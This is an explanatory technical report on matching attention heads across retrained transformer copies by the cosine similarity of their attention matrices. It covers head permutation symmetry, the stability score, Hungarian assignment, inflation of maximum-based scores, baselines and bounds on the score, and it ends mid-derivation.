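# Matching attention heads across models by the cosine similarity of their attention matrices

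## Attention heads and why their numbering differs between models

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for close study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. People name a head by its layer and its place in that layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. These names identify heads only within one model. If someone trains a second model from scratch, its head 9.6 may do something quite different from the first model's 9.6, whose counterpart, if there is one, may be elsewhere. Matching attention heads means finding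 that counterpart.

### From tokens to an attention matrix

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. Each layer in turn adds its output to these vectors. The vectors, as updated so far, are called the residual stream. The matrix $X$ is the residual stream as one head receives it, with one row per token.

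The head has three weight matrices that turn each token's row into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head computes how much token $i$ should read from token $j$ by taking the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key and dividing it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each of those two vectors. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because these dot products grow with $d$, and they suspected that very large scores make the gradients used in training very small.

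A causal mask comes next. The model has to learn to predict the next token, so it must not see it, and the head therefore sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes later in the text than $i$. Last, the softmax turns each row of scores into weights: it raises $e$ to the power of every score and divides by the total of the row. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero. In one line,

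$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{XW_Q\,(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key weights, $M$ is the mask, and $A$ is the head's attention matrix.

Take the three tokens "The", "cat" and "sat", and suppose that the scores in the second row are 2 and 1, and in the third row 1, 3 and 0. The softmax then gives this attention matrix:

| | from "The" | from "cat" | from "sat" | row sum |
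|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" reads | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "cat" reads | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 1 |
| "sat" reads | 0.114 | 0.844 | 0.042 | 1 |

The mask makes every entry above the diagonal zero, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the matrix lower triangular. The first row is the same in every head of every model with this mask, because the first token can attend only to itself.

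### Where a head reads and what it passes on

The matrix $A$ gives only the proportions of the mixture. The information that the head moves also depends on the value weights $W_V$ and on a fourth matrix, the output weights $W_O$, which turn the mixture of values into a vector the head can add to the running state. The head output is $A\,X\,W_V W_O$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the two halves of this product are separable, since $A$ mixes the rows (the tokens) while $W_V W_O$ acts on each token's vector by itself. In the example, "sat" takes 84% of its mixture from "cat". $W_V W_O$ determines whether the head then passes on that the cat is an animal or that the noun is singular, and the table above would be the same either way.

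*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in GPT-2 small as "name movers", which attend to a person's name and make the model more likely to output it. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are similar, but they write in the opposite direction and make the name less likely. Two heads can therefore attend to the same word with opposite effects, so attention alone is limited evidence of what a head does.

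### Why the order within a layer is arbitrary

Descriptions of the transformer usually have a layer lay the results of its $H$ heads side by side and multiply the whole by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and the side-by-side form turns into a plain sum:

$$\big[A_1XW_{V,1}\,|\,\cdots\,|\,A_HXW_{V,H}\big]\,W_O \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{H} A_i\,X\,W_{V,i}W_{O,i}$$

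Now pick any reordering $\pi$ of the heads, and put into slot $i$ all the weights that were in slot $\pi(i)$, including the matching block of the output matrix:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{H} A_{\pi(i)}\,X\,W_{V,\pi(i)}W_{O,\pi(i)} \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{H} A_i\,X\,W_{V,i}W_{O,i}$$

Renumbering the heads only reorders the terms of the sum, as Li and Shen (2026) note in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. Each head's output block must move with it; otherwise the head's values would go through another head's output weights, changing what the layer computes. A layer with 12 heads has 12!, or about 479 million, possible orderings, and each layer can be ordered independently. GPT-2 small therefore has about $10^{104}$ versions that differ only in how their heads are numbered and give the same output for every text.

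This shows that the function of a model does not fix the numbering of its heads. Training does not fix it either, because nothing in the training of a standard transformer favours a particular slot for a certain job. The starting weights of all heads in a layer come from the same random distribution, and the training rule treats all slots alike, so which slot ends up with which job depends on the random seed. Suppose someone retrains GPT-2 small with the same architecture and data but a new seed, and both models develop exactly one head of some kind in layer 5. The chance that the two heads have the same number is one in twelve. Trott (2025) likewise argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that, even with equal architecture and data, there is no intrinsic reason for the same index to do the same job in two models.

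Trott notes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a head's index within its layer is arbitrary, but its layer is not. Layers run one after the other, so swapping two of them would generally change the model. Still, a head's layer is only a loose guide to where a similar head will be in another model. Trott looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in nine seeds each of four small models from Pythia, a public family of research models. These heads tended to appear at about the same time, around 1,000 steps into training, but their position varied considerably more, especially between models of different sizes.

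Heads mostly keep their numbers when two models start from the same trained weights. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found cosine similarities of about 0.99 and higher between the weights of corresponding layers. Head 5 of the instruction-tuned version is head 5 of the base model, slightly changed. As a control, Wang shuffled the heads of one layer in each of three models (one of them not among the eight) without changing what the layer computes, and the similarity of the attention weights dropped from above 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15. Long further training on code or mathematics lowered the similarity of whole layers to between 0.52 and 0.75. That is well above the similarity after shuffling, which suggests that most heads kept their places, though Wang did not test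 this.

### Comparing equal positions anyway

In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when two unrelated models are compared position by position despite the differences in numbering. They used Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For each head they computed a lookback ratio, which is the head's average attention to the prompt tokens divided by the sum of that average and its average attention to the answer so far. A low ratio means that the head attends mostly to the answer so far, which earlier work had found to be a sign of hallucination.

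When asked to describe a restaurant from a record that lists it as closed on Mondays, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both wrote that it opens Monday to Sunday. At the invented "Sunday", the two models' ratios across all 32 × 32 layer and head positions correlated at r = 0.04. At layer 30, head 13, the ratio was close to its maximum in Llama-2-7B and close to zero in Mistral-7B. Over 104 hallucinated words that the two models had in common, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19. The ratios don't show a common trend across layers either. If both models had higher ratios in their early layers, for example, r would be clearly positive whatever the order of the heads.

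A correlation near zero would appear whether the models had the same heads in a different order or different heads altogether. The two models also differ in far more than their seed, and the word stood in different sentences at different places in the two answers. Another result weakly supports the idea that the heads are the same but reordered. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained a hallucination detector on the lookback ratios of five models and tested it on a sixth, with each of the six serving as the test model in turn. It scored 51.5 on average, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When they first reordered the heads within each layer to line up their average ratios, the average score rose to 57.1, although the score for Qwen2.5-3B fell from 54.3 to 50.1.

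### What two models have in common

The vectors inside two models cannot be compared directly, because each model has its own coordinates for them. Li and Shen explain that we can rotate a model's whole running state by a matrix $G$, so that $X$ becomes $XG$, by multiplying every weight matrix that writes to it by $G$ and every one that reads from it by the reverse rotation. Once the normalisation steps are in a suitable form, this changes every number in the running state but leaves the model's answers the same. Since nothing in training selects one rotation over another, two models can end up with different coordinates.

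McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured this effect in nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models that differ in their random seed. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a model's vectors from a set of learned directions, on one model and applied it to another. It did worse than always guessing the average vector. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of text, it did almost as well as on the model it was trained on. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

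Attention matrices do not have this problem. The rotated model computes its queries as $XG\,G^\top W_Q = XW_Q$, the same as before, and its keys are likewise unchanged, so $A$ does not change. Within each head, multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix and $W_K$ by its inverse transpose changes the queries and keys but not their dot products, so $A$ again stays the same. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that earlier work had shown that head permutations and linear changes of this sort are the only symmetries of plain attention (position encodings alter the list). Of these, only permutations affect the attention matrices, and they change only the matrices' numbering.

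Two attention matrices can be compared because their rows and columns stand for tokens of the text. In any model that reads the same tokens, the entry in row 3, column 2 is the share of the third token's attention that goes to the second. The matching method in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) relies on this. It requires both models to split the text in the same way, as retrained copies of a model do. Llama-2-7B, however, splits "Wednesday" into three tokens while Mistral-7B keeps it whole, so a sentence with that word in it gives matrices of different sizes.

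### Circuits and the universality hypothesis

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute, want to match heads across models. They typically find circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that together do a recognisable job. The name movers belong to one. Given "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", GPT-2 small continues with "Anna". Researchers traced this to a list of heads, including 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which steer attention away from the repeated name, and the name movers, which output the remaining one. The list applies only to GPT-2 small, because heads with the same numbers in another model don't necessarily do the same jobs.

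Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. If it is true, work on one model helps with the next; otherwise, a circuit may be an accident of one training run. Bali and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data about a disease. They say nobody should treat a circuit in that model as an account of the disease until the same circuit has appeared under several seeds, and add that researchers rarely run this check.

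The evidence so far is mixed. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* studied how models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare two numbers, and found much the same circuit throughout the Qwen family but qualitatively different ones in other families. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) returned to the name task with GPT-2 small and five models of the same size from Stanford's Mistral project (no relation to Mistral-7B), which differ from one another in their random seed. It swapped head outputs between prompts to look for the smallest set of heads that carries the behaviour. At the stricter of two thresholds, GPT-2 small needed four heads and the other five models needed two or three.

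Studies of this kind require a new search of every model, using a task whose right answer is known, and they cover only the heads that matter for that task. They also don't show whether the two heads in one model correspond to any of the four in another. To match every head without using a task, Bali and colleagues ran retrained copies of a model on the same prompts and paired the heads whose attention matrices were most similar.

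## The matching procedure step by step

Bali and colleagues released their method in February 2026 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML the same year. They choose one of the retrained copies as the anchor model, whose heads they want to match, and use the others as comparison models. They run every model on the same fixed list of texts, called the prompt set. In the main version, they search only the corresponding layer of each comparison model, so the candidates for a layer 5 head in the anchor model are the layer 5 heads in the comparison model.

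### The four formulas

Let $A_i^m(p)$ be the attention matrix of head $i$ in anchor model $m$ on prompt $p$, and let $A_j^n(p)$ be that of candidate head $j$ in comparison model $n$. Step one is to flatten both matrices, which means laying their rows end to end so that a 3 × 3 table becomes a list of nine numbers, and to take the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$s_{ij}^{(m,n)}(p)=\frac{\mathrm{vec}\,A_i^m(p)\cdot \mathrm{vec}\,A_j^n(p)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}\,A_i^m(p)\rVert\;\lVert \mathrm{vec}\,A_j^n(p)\rVert}$$

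The numerator of the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of the two matrices' corresponding weights. The denominator is the product of the matrices' norms, where a norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Attention weights are never negative, so the score lies between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1 only if the two matrices are identical. The zeros that the causal mask puts above the diagonal don't affect the numerator or the denominator.

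Step two averages this score over the prompt set $\mathcal{P}$, with equal weight for each prompt, however long it is:

$$\bar{s}_{ij}^{(m,n)}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}} s_{ij}^{(m,n)}(p)$$

Step three takes the highest of these averages among the $H$ candidate heads. The candidate that has it is the best match:

$$s_{i}^{(m,n)}=\max_{j\in\{1,\dots,H\}} \bar{s}_{ij}^{(m,n)}$$

Step four averages the best-match similarity over all comparison models. With $N$ copies in total there are $N-1$ of them, and the result is the head's stability score:

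$$S_{i}^{(m)}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m} s_{i}^{(m,n)}$$

The procedure must average the similarities over prompts before taking the maximum over candidate heads, so that each anchor head gets one partner per comparison model, the same for all prompts. If it took the maximum first, the partner could change from prompt to prompt, and the score would be at least as high and usually higher because it would average the best match for each prompt.

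A stability score close to 1 means that nearly every copy has a head almost identical to the original. A score of 0.8 could mean that every copy has a fairly similar head, or that half of the copies have an almost identical one and the rest have only a poor match. Distinguishing these cases requires the scores from step three, which Bali and colleagues plot separately for each comparison model in one of their 8-layer architectures.

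### Pseudocode and the number of comparisons

```
input: anchor model m, comparison models, prompt set P

for each model and each prompt p in P:
    run the model on p and store all its attention matrices

for each layer l:
    for each anchor head i in layer l:
        for each comparison model n:
            for each candidate head j in layer l of n:
                mean_sim[j] = average over p in P of
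                    cosine(flatten(A[m,l,i,p]), flatten(A[n,l,j,p]))
            best_match[n] = the j with the highest mean_sim[j]
            best_sim[n]   = mean_sim[best_match[n]]
        stability[l,i] = average of best_sim[n] over all n
```

With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the search compares $L \times H^2$ pairs of heads for every comparison model. Bali and colleagues trained 50 copies of each of 24 small architectures, which have 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads each, and five copies of each of two versions of GPT-2 small. They also tried a variant in which every head of the comparison model is a candidate, whatever its layer, which raises the number of pairs to $(L \times H)^2$. For one anchor model this makes:

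| Architecture | Comparison models | Head pairs, same layer | Head pairs, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers of 8 heads | 49 | 25,088 | 200,704 |
| 8 layers of 16 heads | 49 | 100,352 | 802,816 |
| GPT-2 small (12 of 12) | 4 | 6,912 | 82,944 |

Each pair of heads needs one cosine per prompt. With the 100 prompts that Bali and colleagues used, the first row requires about 2.5 million cosines in the same-layer version, each a sum over at most a few thousand numbers. Each model runs only once per prompt, so 50 copies require 5,000 runs. The cosine of two heads is the same in both directions, so the stored similarities can be reused when another copy is the anchor model.

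The all-layer variant never gives a lower score than the same-layer variant, because its candidates include the heads of the same layer. Bali and colleagues found that it gave slightly higher scores, which they attributed to the larger pool of candidates, and much the same pattern across layers. Some version of the wider search is necessary when two models have different numbers of layers, because "the same layer" then has no clear meaning.

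### A worked example

Suppose an anchor head has the following attention matrix on a three-token prompt, and the comparison model has three candidate heads in the same layer. Each cell contains one row of a head's matrix.

| | first token | second token | third token | cosine with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor head | [1, 0, 0] | [0.9, 0.1, 0] | [0.1, 0.8, 0.1] | |
| Candidate A | [1, 0, 0] | [0.8, 0.2, 0] | [0.2, 0.7, 0.1] | 0.993 |
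| Candidate B | [1, 0, 0] | [0.5, 0.5, 0] | [0.33, 0.33, 0.33] | 0.86 |
| Candidate C | [1, 0, 0] | [0, 1, 0] | [0, 0, 1] | 0.44 |

The anchor head mostly attends to the token before the current one, and so does candidate A. For these two, the products of matching entries add up to 1 in the first row, 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 in the second and 0.02 + 0.56 + 0.01 = 0.59 in the third, a total of 2.33. The squared entries add up to 2.48 for the anchor head and 2.22 for candidate A. The cosine is therefore

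$$\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{2.48 \times 2.22}} \approx 0.993$$

Candidate B spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see, with no preference for the previous token, yet it scores 0.86, partly because the first row is the same in every head. Readers used to correlations may therefore mistake 0.86 for good agreement. Candidate C attends only to the current token and scores 0.44.

If the three candidates score 0.90, 0.94 and 0.40 on a second prompt, their averages are about 0.95, 0.90 and 0.42, so A is the best match even though B scored higher on the second prompt. If the best match in a second comparison model averages 0.88, the stability score over the two models is about 0.91.

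### Precursors in 2019 and 2020

The first two steps predate the method. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) used them in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* to measure how fine-tuning changes the heads of BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions and so has no causal mask. For each of seven language tasks, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on up to 1,000 examples, flattened each head's attention weights, took the cosine between the two versions of the head, and averaged over the examples. The last two layers changed most on all tasks but one. They compared heads at the same positions, which is reasonable because heads mostly keep their positions when a model is trained further.

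In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) compared BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, in two sizes each. For every head in a layer of one model, they found the most similar head in a layer of another, then averaged the similarity scores over the first layer's heads. They measured similarity by the size of the difference between the attention matrices, by Pearson correlation and by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions, but not by cosine. They concluded that different models have pairs of heads that behave similarly, although the heads of a layer taken together differ more.

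Wu and colleagues also compared models that split text differently. They converted each attention matrix from tokens to whole words by summing the attention to a word's parts and averaging the attention from them. If a model splits "Wednesday" into three tokens, the conversion adds the three columns into one and averages the three rows into one, so every row still sums to 1. The cosine method could use the same conversion to compare models with different tokenisers, but it would lose the pattern of attention between the parts of a word.

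Bali and colleagues combined the cosine similarity of flattened attention matrices with the search and added an average over many retrained copies. To their knowledge, they were the first to compare attention heads across seeds in decoder-only transformers, which are GPT-like models with a causal mask.

### What the maximum does

Taking the maximum is the simplest way to solve the numbering problem from the previous section. The maximum of a list doesn't depend on the list's order, so renumbering the comparison model's heads changes no score. Renumbering the anchor model's heads moves each score with its head and leaves the layer's average unchanged.

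The maximum does allow two anchor heads to have the same best match. Take a layer with two heads in each model and these averaged similarities:

| | candidate 1 | candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| anchor head 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| anchor head 2 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Candidate 1 is the best match for both anchor heads, so the layer's average is (0.95 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.945. Candidate 2, which might be a head that the anchor model lacks, doesn't affect this average. If the two models swap roles, anchor head 1 is the best match for both candidate 1, at 0.95, and candidate 2, at 0.90, so the average is 0.925. The score is therefore asymmetric, even though cosine similarity is symmetric.

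With more heads, the scores in the two directions can differ much more. Suppose an anchor layer has eight identical heads, and a comparison layer has one head of that kind and seven others that each have a similarity of 0.5 to it. All eight anchor heads have a perfect match, so the layer scores 1.0. In the other direction, it scores (1 + 7 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.56. The score of 1.0 means that each anchor head exists in the other model, not that the two layers contain the same heads.

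Some heads in the same layer resemble one another. Bali and colleagues compared the heads within each layer and found them most alike in early and late layers, which also have the highest stability scores. Anchor heads probably share matches most often in those layers, though they do not report how many do, which would be easy to count. For comparison, if eight anchor heads each picked one of eight candidates at random, they would pick about 5.3 different candidates on average, leaving the rest unmatched.

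### One-to-one assignment and the Hungarian algorithm

One-to-one assignment uses each candidate only once and selects the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. The two-head example has two possible assignments. Pairing 1 with 1 and 2 with 2 gives an average of (0.95 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.775, and the crossed pairing gives (0.90 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.92. The crossed pairing is therefore selected, although it breaks up the most similar pair in the table. A simpler procedure that takes the best pair first and then the best of what remains would give 0.775.

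Trying all assignments is hopeless for larger layers. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best one in a number of operations that grows with $H^3$. It works on costs, so one first subtracts every similarity from the highest one, which gives [0, 0.05] and [0.01, 0.35] for the two rows above. It then goes as follows:

1. Subtract from each row its smallest entry. The rows become [0, 0.05] and [0, 0.34].
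2. Subtract from each column its smallest entry. The rows become [0, 0] and [0, 0.29].
3. Look for a set of zeros with exactly one in each row and column. Here it consists of anchor head 1 with candidate 2 and anchor head 2 with candidate 1, and the work is done.
4. If there is no such set, cover all the zeros with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible. Subtract the smallest uncovered entry from all uncovered entries, add it to the entries where two lines cross, and go back to step 3.

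The subtractions don't change the ranking of assignments because every assignment uses exactly one entry from each row and one from each column. Subtracting 0.01 from a whole row, for example, lowers every assignment's total by 0.01. At the end no entry is negative, so an assignment of all zeros must have the lowest total.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention*, the study of symmetries mentioned in the previous section, applies the algorithm to the weights of heads. For each head, *Functional Equivalence in Attention* computes the product of the query and key weights, $M = W_Q W_K^\top$, and the product of the value and output weights, $N = W_V W_O$. The cost of pairing head $i$ of one model with head $j$ of the other is

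$$C_{ij}=\lVert \bar{M}_i-\bar{M}_j\rVert^2+\lVert N_i-N_j\rVert^2$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the bar means that one has subtracted from each row its average, to allow for the fact that the softmax ignores a constant added to all the scores in a row. Unlike a comparison of attention matrices, this cost takes in what the head passes on.

The researchers tested the result on 6-layer models with 4 heads per layer. Four heads have only 24 possible orderings, so they could try them all. They retrained the first attention layer from new random weights while holding the other layers fixed, and measured how much the loss rose along the straight line between the weights of two such models. A good ordering keeps the rise small. The ordering that the algorithm picked had an average rank between 2.2 and 4.7 out of 24, depending on the dataset and the position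 encoding. It was not always the best, because the smallest distance between weights does not guarantee the smallest rise in loss, but its rise exceeded that of the best ordering by only 2 to 5% of the gap between the best ordering and no reordering.

In that test the two models shared all their other layers, so their running states had the same coordinates. Fully retrained copies do not share coordinates, and rotating the running state changes $M$ and $N$ but not the attention matrices. The cost above could then be large even for two heads that do the same thing. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) also permutes heads by their weights first, then adjusts the parameters inside selected pairs. For retrained copies, it seems simpler to run the Hungarian algorithm on the attention similarities of Bali and colleagues.

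Hungarian matching is unnecessary for checking whether a single head has a lookalike in another model, because the result does not depend on which other heads match the same candidate. It can still matter for a layer average meant to describe how far two models agree. Bali and colleagues say their score makes it unnecessary because the score does not depend on the order of the heads. That is true of the score, but it is also true of both values here, 0.945 and 0.92, and only the one-to-one value falls when several anchor heads match the same candidate. Hungarian matching also takes little computing time, since a layer has at most 16 heads.

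The best evidence on how much the choice between the row-by-row maximum and one-to-one assignment matters in practice comes from neurons in image networks. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a network with different seeds and matched their neurons by correlation, using both methods. They called the row-by-row maximum a semi-matching, a term from graph theory. Its total correlation is always at least as high as that of the one-to-one assignment, because it matches each neuron to the one it correlates with most. The two methods gave the same partner for most neurons in the first layer, especially those with high correlations. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner often had a much lower correlation.

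Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same job. If one has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron, even though the second network handles faces well. A low one-to-one score is therefore weak evidence that a head has no counterpart, and a high maximum is weak evidence that the layers agree. A study should report both scores, because a large gap between them points to layers where the models have different numbers of similar heads.

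### More candidates, higher scores

The highest of several numbers tends to be above their average even when they are all noise. Suppose that an anchor head has no true counterpart, and that its similarities to the candidates scatter around some chance level following a normal distribution. The chance that all $n$ of them lie below a value $x$ (in standard deviations from the mean) is $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. From this follows the expected value of the highest, a special case of the formula in Cook (2022), *Order statistics for normal distributions*:

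$$E_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,\varphi(x)\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal density. The integral has to be computed numerically, but Chen and Tyler (1999) give the approximation $\Phi^{-1}(0.5264^{1/n})$, which is within 0.01 of the exact value for 8 and 16 candidates.

| Candidates | Example | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | one layer of 8 heads | 1.42 |
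| 12 | one layer of GPT-2 small | 1.63 |
| 16 | one layer of 16 heads | 1.77 |
| 64 | all heads, 8 layers of 8 | about 2.3 |
| 144 | all heads of GPT-2 small | about 2.6 |

Suppose chance similarity has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A head with no counterpart would then score 0.74 when matched against a layer of 8 heads, 0.78 against a layer of 16, and about 0.86 against all the heads in GPT-2 small. Averaging over 49 comparison models does not remove this increase, because the maximum is taken for each model before averaging. These figures are rough because similarities cannot exceed 1 and heads in a layer are not independent. If several candidates are near-copies, the search covers fewer distinct heads, so the increase is smaller.

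The effect matters most in comparisons between architectures. Bali and colleagues found that the gap between the most and the least stable layer is somewhat larger in models with 8 heads per layer than in otherwise comparable ones with 16. Taking the maximum over more heads would by itself produce a difference in this direction, because extra candidates raise low scores more than scores already close to 1. A fair comparison would draw 8 of the 16 candidates at random, take the highest score among them, and average over many draws.

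Layers of one architecture all have the same number of candidate heads, which makes it safer to compare their scores. But the chance level and the scatter around it may still vary between layers. If a layer's heads are all much alike, any candidate matches well, so the score is high whether or not training reproduces individual heads.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found the same problem in research that compares whole layers and reports the best-scoring pair. They filled the layers of two imaginary models with independent random numbers, so that the models had nothing in common, and the best score still rose as they went from 2 layers to 128. Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its response to one text is set against the other model's response to another text, and to repeat the entire search, including the maximum.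 Many such shuffles show how high the best score gets by chance. With $\tau$ as the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right)$$

When Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the highest corrected score, the inflation remained. The maximum therefore has to be taken inside the shuffled calculation, a procedure that *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since adopted for all its measures.

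Correcting the similarity score by shuffling prompts works less well for attention heads. The prompts must be of equal length, which is easy to arrange, but the correction also removes similarity that comes from a shared fixed pattern. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token has the same attention matrix on every text of a given length. Its similarity to the same kind of head in another model is as high after shuffling as before, so the corrected score would be zero even though the two heads match perfectly. Shuffling can still show whether two heads respond similarly to particular texts.

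Another partial remedy is to choose the match on one half of the prompts and compute its score on the other half, as *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) does for semi-matched neurons. This removes the part of the rise that comes from luck with particular prompts. But if one of 16 unrelated candidates really is a little more similar to the anchor head than the others, it will also be more similar on the second half.

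### Baselines for a similarity score

A score such as 0.70, which Bali and colleagues report for the least stable layer of one 8-layer architecture, means little without a baseline score for unrelated heads. They don't report one, but they have published their code and the weights of all copies, so other researchers could compute it. Four baselines seem suitable.

**Random pairing** replaces the best match with a random candidate from the same layer. Its expected score is the average of the similarity table, which is 0.85 in the two-head example, so it needs no further computation. The gap between this score and the best-match score overstates the true agreement, because the best match is chosen for having the highest similarity and the random one is not. Taking the best match from the same number of heads in a different layer would be a closer comparison, although some of those heads may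 be real counterparts.

**Equal-position pairing** matches each head with the head at the same position in the other model, such as head 3 with head 3. For retrained copies, this amounts to random pairing. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result within single models, from work on saving computation by reusing one layer's attention in the next. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, heads at equal positions in neighbouring layers had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of around 0.2 (identical heads have 0), and random pairs had about the same. When each head was paired with the most similar one instead, the divergence fell below 0.1 in most layers. Some of that drop must come from choosing the best of about 32 heads, but the paper does not separate out this effect. When one model is a fine-tuned version of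 the other, the best match should usually be the head with the same number, which makes a good test of the matching code.

**Untrained models.** Running the same search on models with random weights shows how much similarity comes from the architecture alone. Wu and colleagues compared the activations of untrained models using CKA and found that even these models resembled others of their own family more than those of another family. With attention matrices, however, two untrained models may look more alike than two trained ones, because heads with small starting weights spread their attention fairly evenly, and two perfectly even heads have a cosine similarity of 1. Matching trained anchor heads to the heads of an untrained model is more informative. In the three-token example, this would give a similarity close to candidate B's 0.86. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces*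 (2026) uses an analogous reference for weights, comparing the similarities between heads with those of random subspaces.

**Mutual best match** keeps only the pairs in which each head is the other's best match. In the two-head example, this pairs anchor head 1 with candidate 1 and leaves anchor head 2 and candidate 2 unmatched, whereas the one-to-one assignment would give both a partner. The filter removes shared matches and makes the result symmetric, but many heads pass it by chance. In a table of $H \times H$ independent random similarities, an entry is the highest in both its row and its column with probability $1/(2H-1)$, so on average a fraction $H/(2H-1)$ of the anchor heads has a mutual match. That is 53% for 8 heads and 52% for 16, so finding mutual matches for half of the heads in a layer would be no evidence of agreement.

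## How the cosine score behaves on attention matrices

Part of the similarity between two heads comes from arithmetic rather than training. Bali and colleagues don't calculate how large that part is. The derivations below are new to this report and start from the definition of the score, except where a source is cited.

### The range of the score

In matrix notation, the cosine from the previous section is the Frobenius inner product of the two attention matrices divided by the product of their norms:

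$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{\langle A,B\rangle_F}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F},\qquad \langle A,B\rangle_F=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}B_{ij}$$

*IAM* (Zhao, Li and Zhao, 2025) uses the same formula to match each head of a large model with the most similar head in a smaller one. It flattens only the lower triangle of each matrix, which gives the same value because the masked entries are zero.

Cosine similarity is usually used to compare the directions of vectors regardless of their size, but the size and direction of an attention matrix are linked. Every row sums to 1, so all matrices for a text of $n$ tokens have the same total, $n$, and their norms depend only on how concentrated the attention is. A row with all its attention on one token has norm 1. If row $i$ spreads its attention evenly over the $i$ tokens available to it, its norm is $1/\sqrt{i}$, the lowest possible. Below, a sharp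 head is one where every row puts all its attention on one token, and an even head is one where every row spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens.

The score lies between 0 and 1, as noted earlier, but with a causal mask it cannot reach 0. The first row, which is the same in every head, contributes $1 \times 1 = 1$ to the inner product of any two heads, and the other rows cannot subtract from that. No row has a norm above 1, so neither matrix has a norm above $\sqrt{n}$, and the denominator is at most $n$. Therefore

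$$\cos(A,B)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{n}$$

A head that always attends to the current token and one that always attends to the previous token reach this bound, because both are sharp and they agree only in the first row. Their score is 0.20 on a text of 5 tokens and 0.02 on one of 50, although the two heads differ just as much on the short text as on the long one. Real heads can only come close to the bound, since the softmax gives every visible token some weight. Models without a mask, such as BERT, have no fixed first row, so the lower bound for their heads' scores is 0.

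If the software puts a start marker before each text, the marker is the first token and counts towards $n$. The configuration that Bali and colleagues publish for their small models enables the marker by default.

### Scores against an even head

Let $E$ be the matrix of an even head. Its squared norm is $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$, which is called the harmonic number $H_n$ and grows slowly, roughly as $\ln n + 0.58$. (The $H$ without a subscript in the previous section was the number of heads.) In the inner product with another head $A$, $E$ multiplies every visible weight in row $i$ by the same $1/i$. The weights in that row of $A$ sum to 1, so the row contributes exactly $1/i$ wherever $A$ attends. The whole inner product is then $H_n$, and

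$$\cos(A,E)=\frac{H_n}{\lVert A\rVert_F\sqrt{H_n}}=\frac{\sqrt{H_n}}{\lVert A\rVert_F}$$

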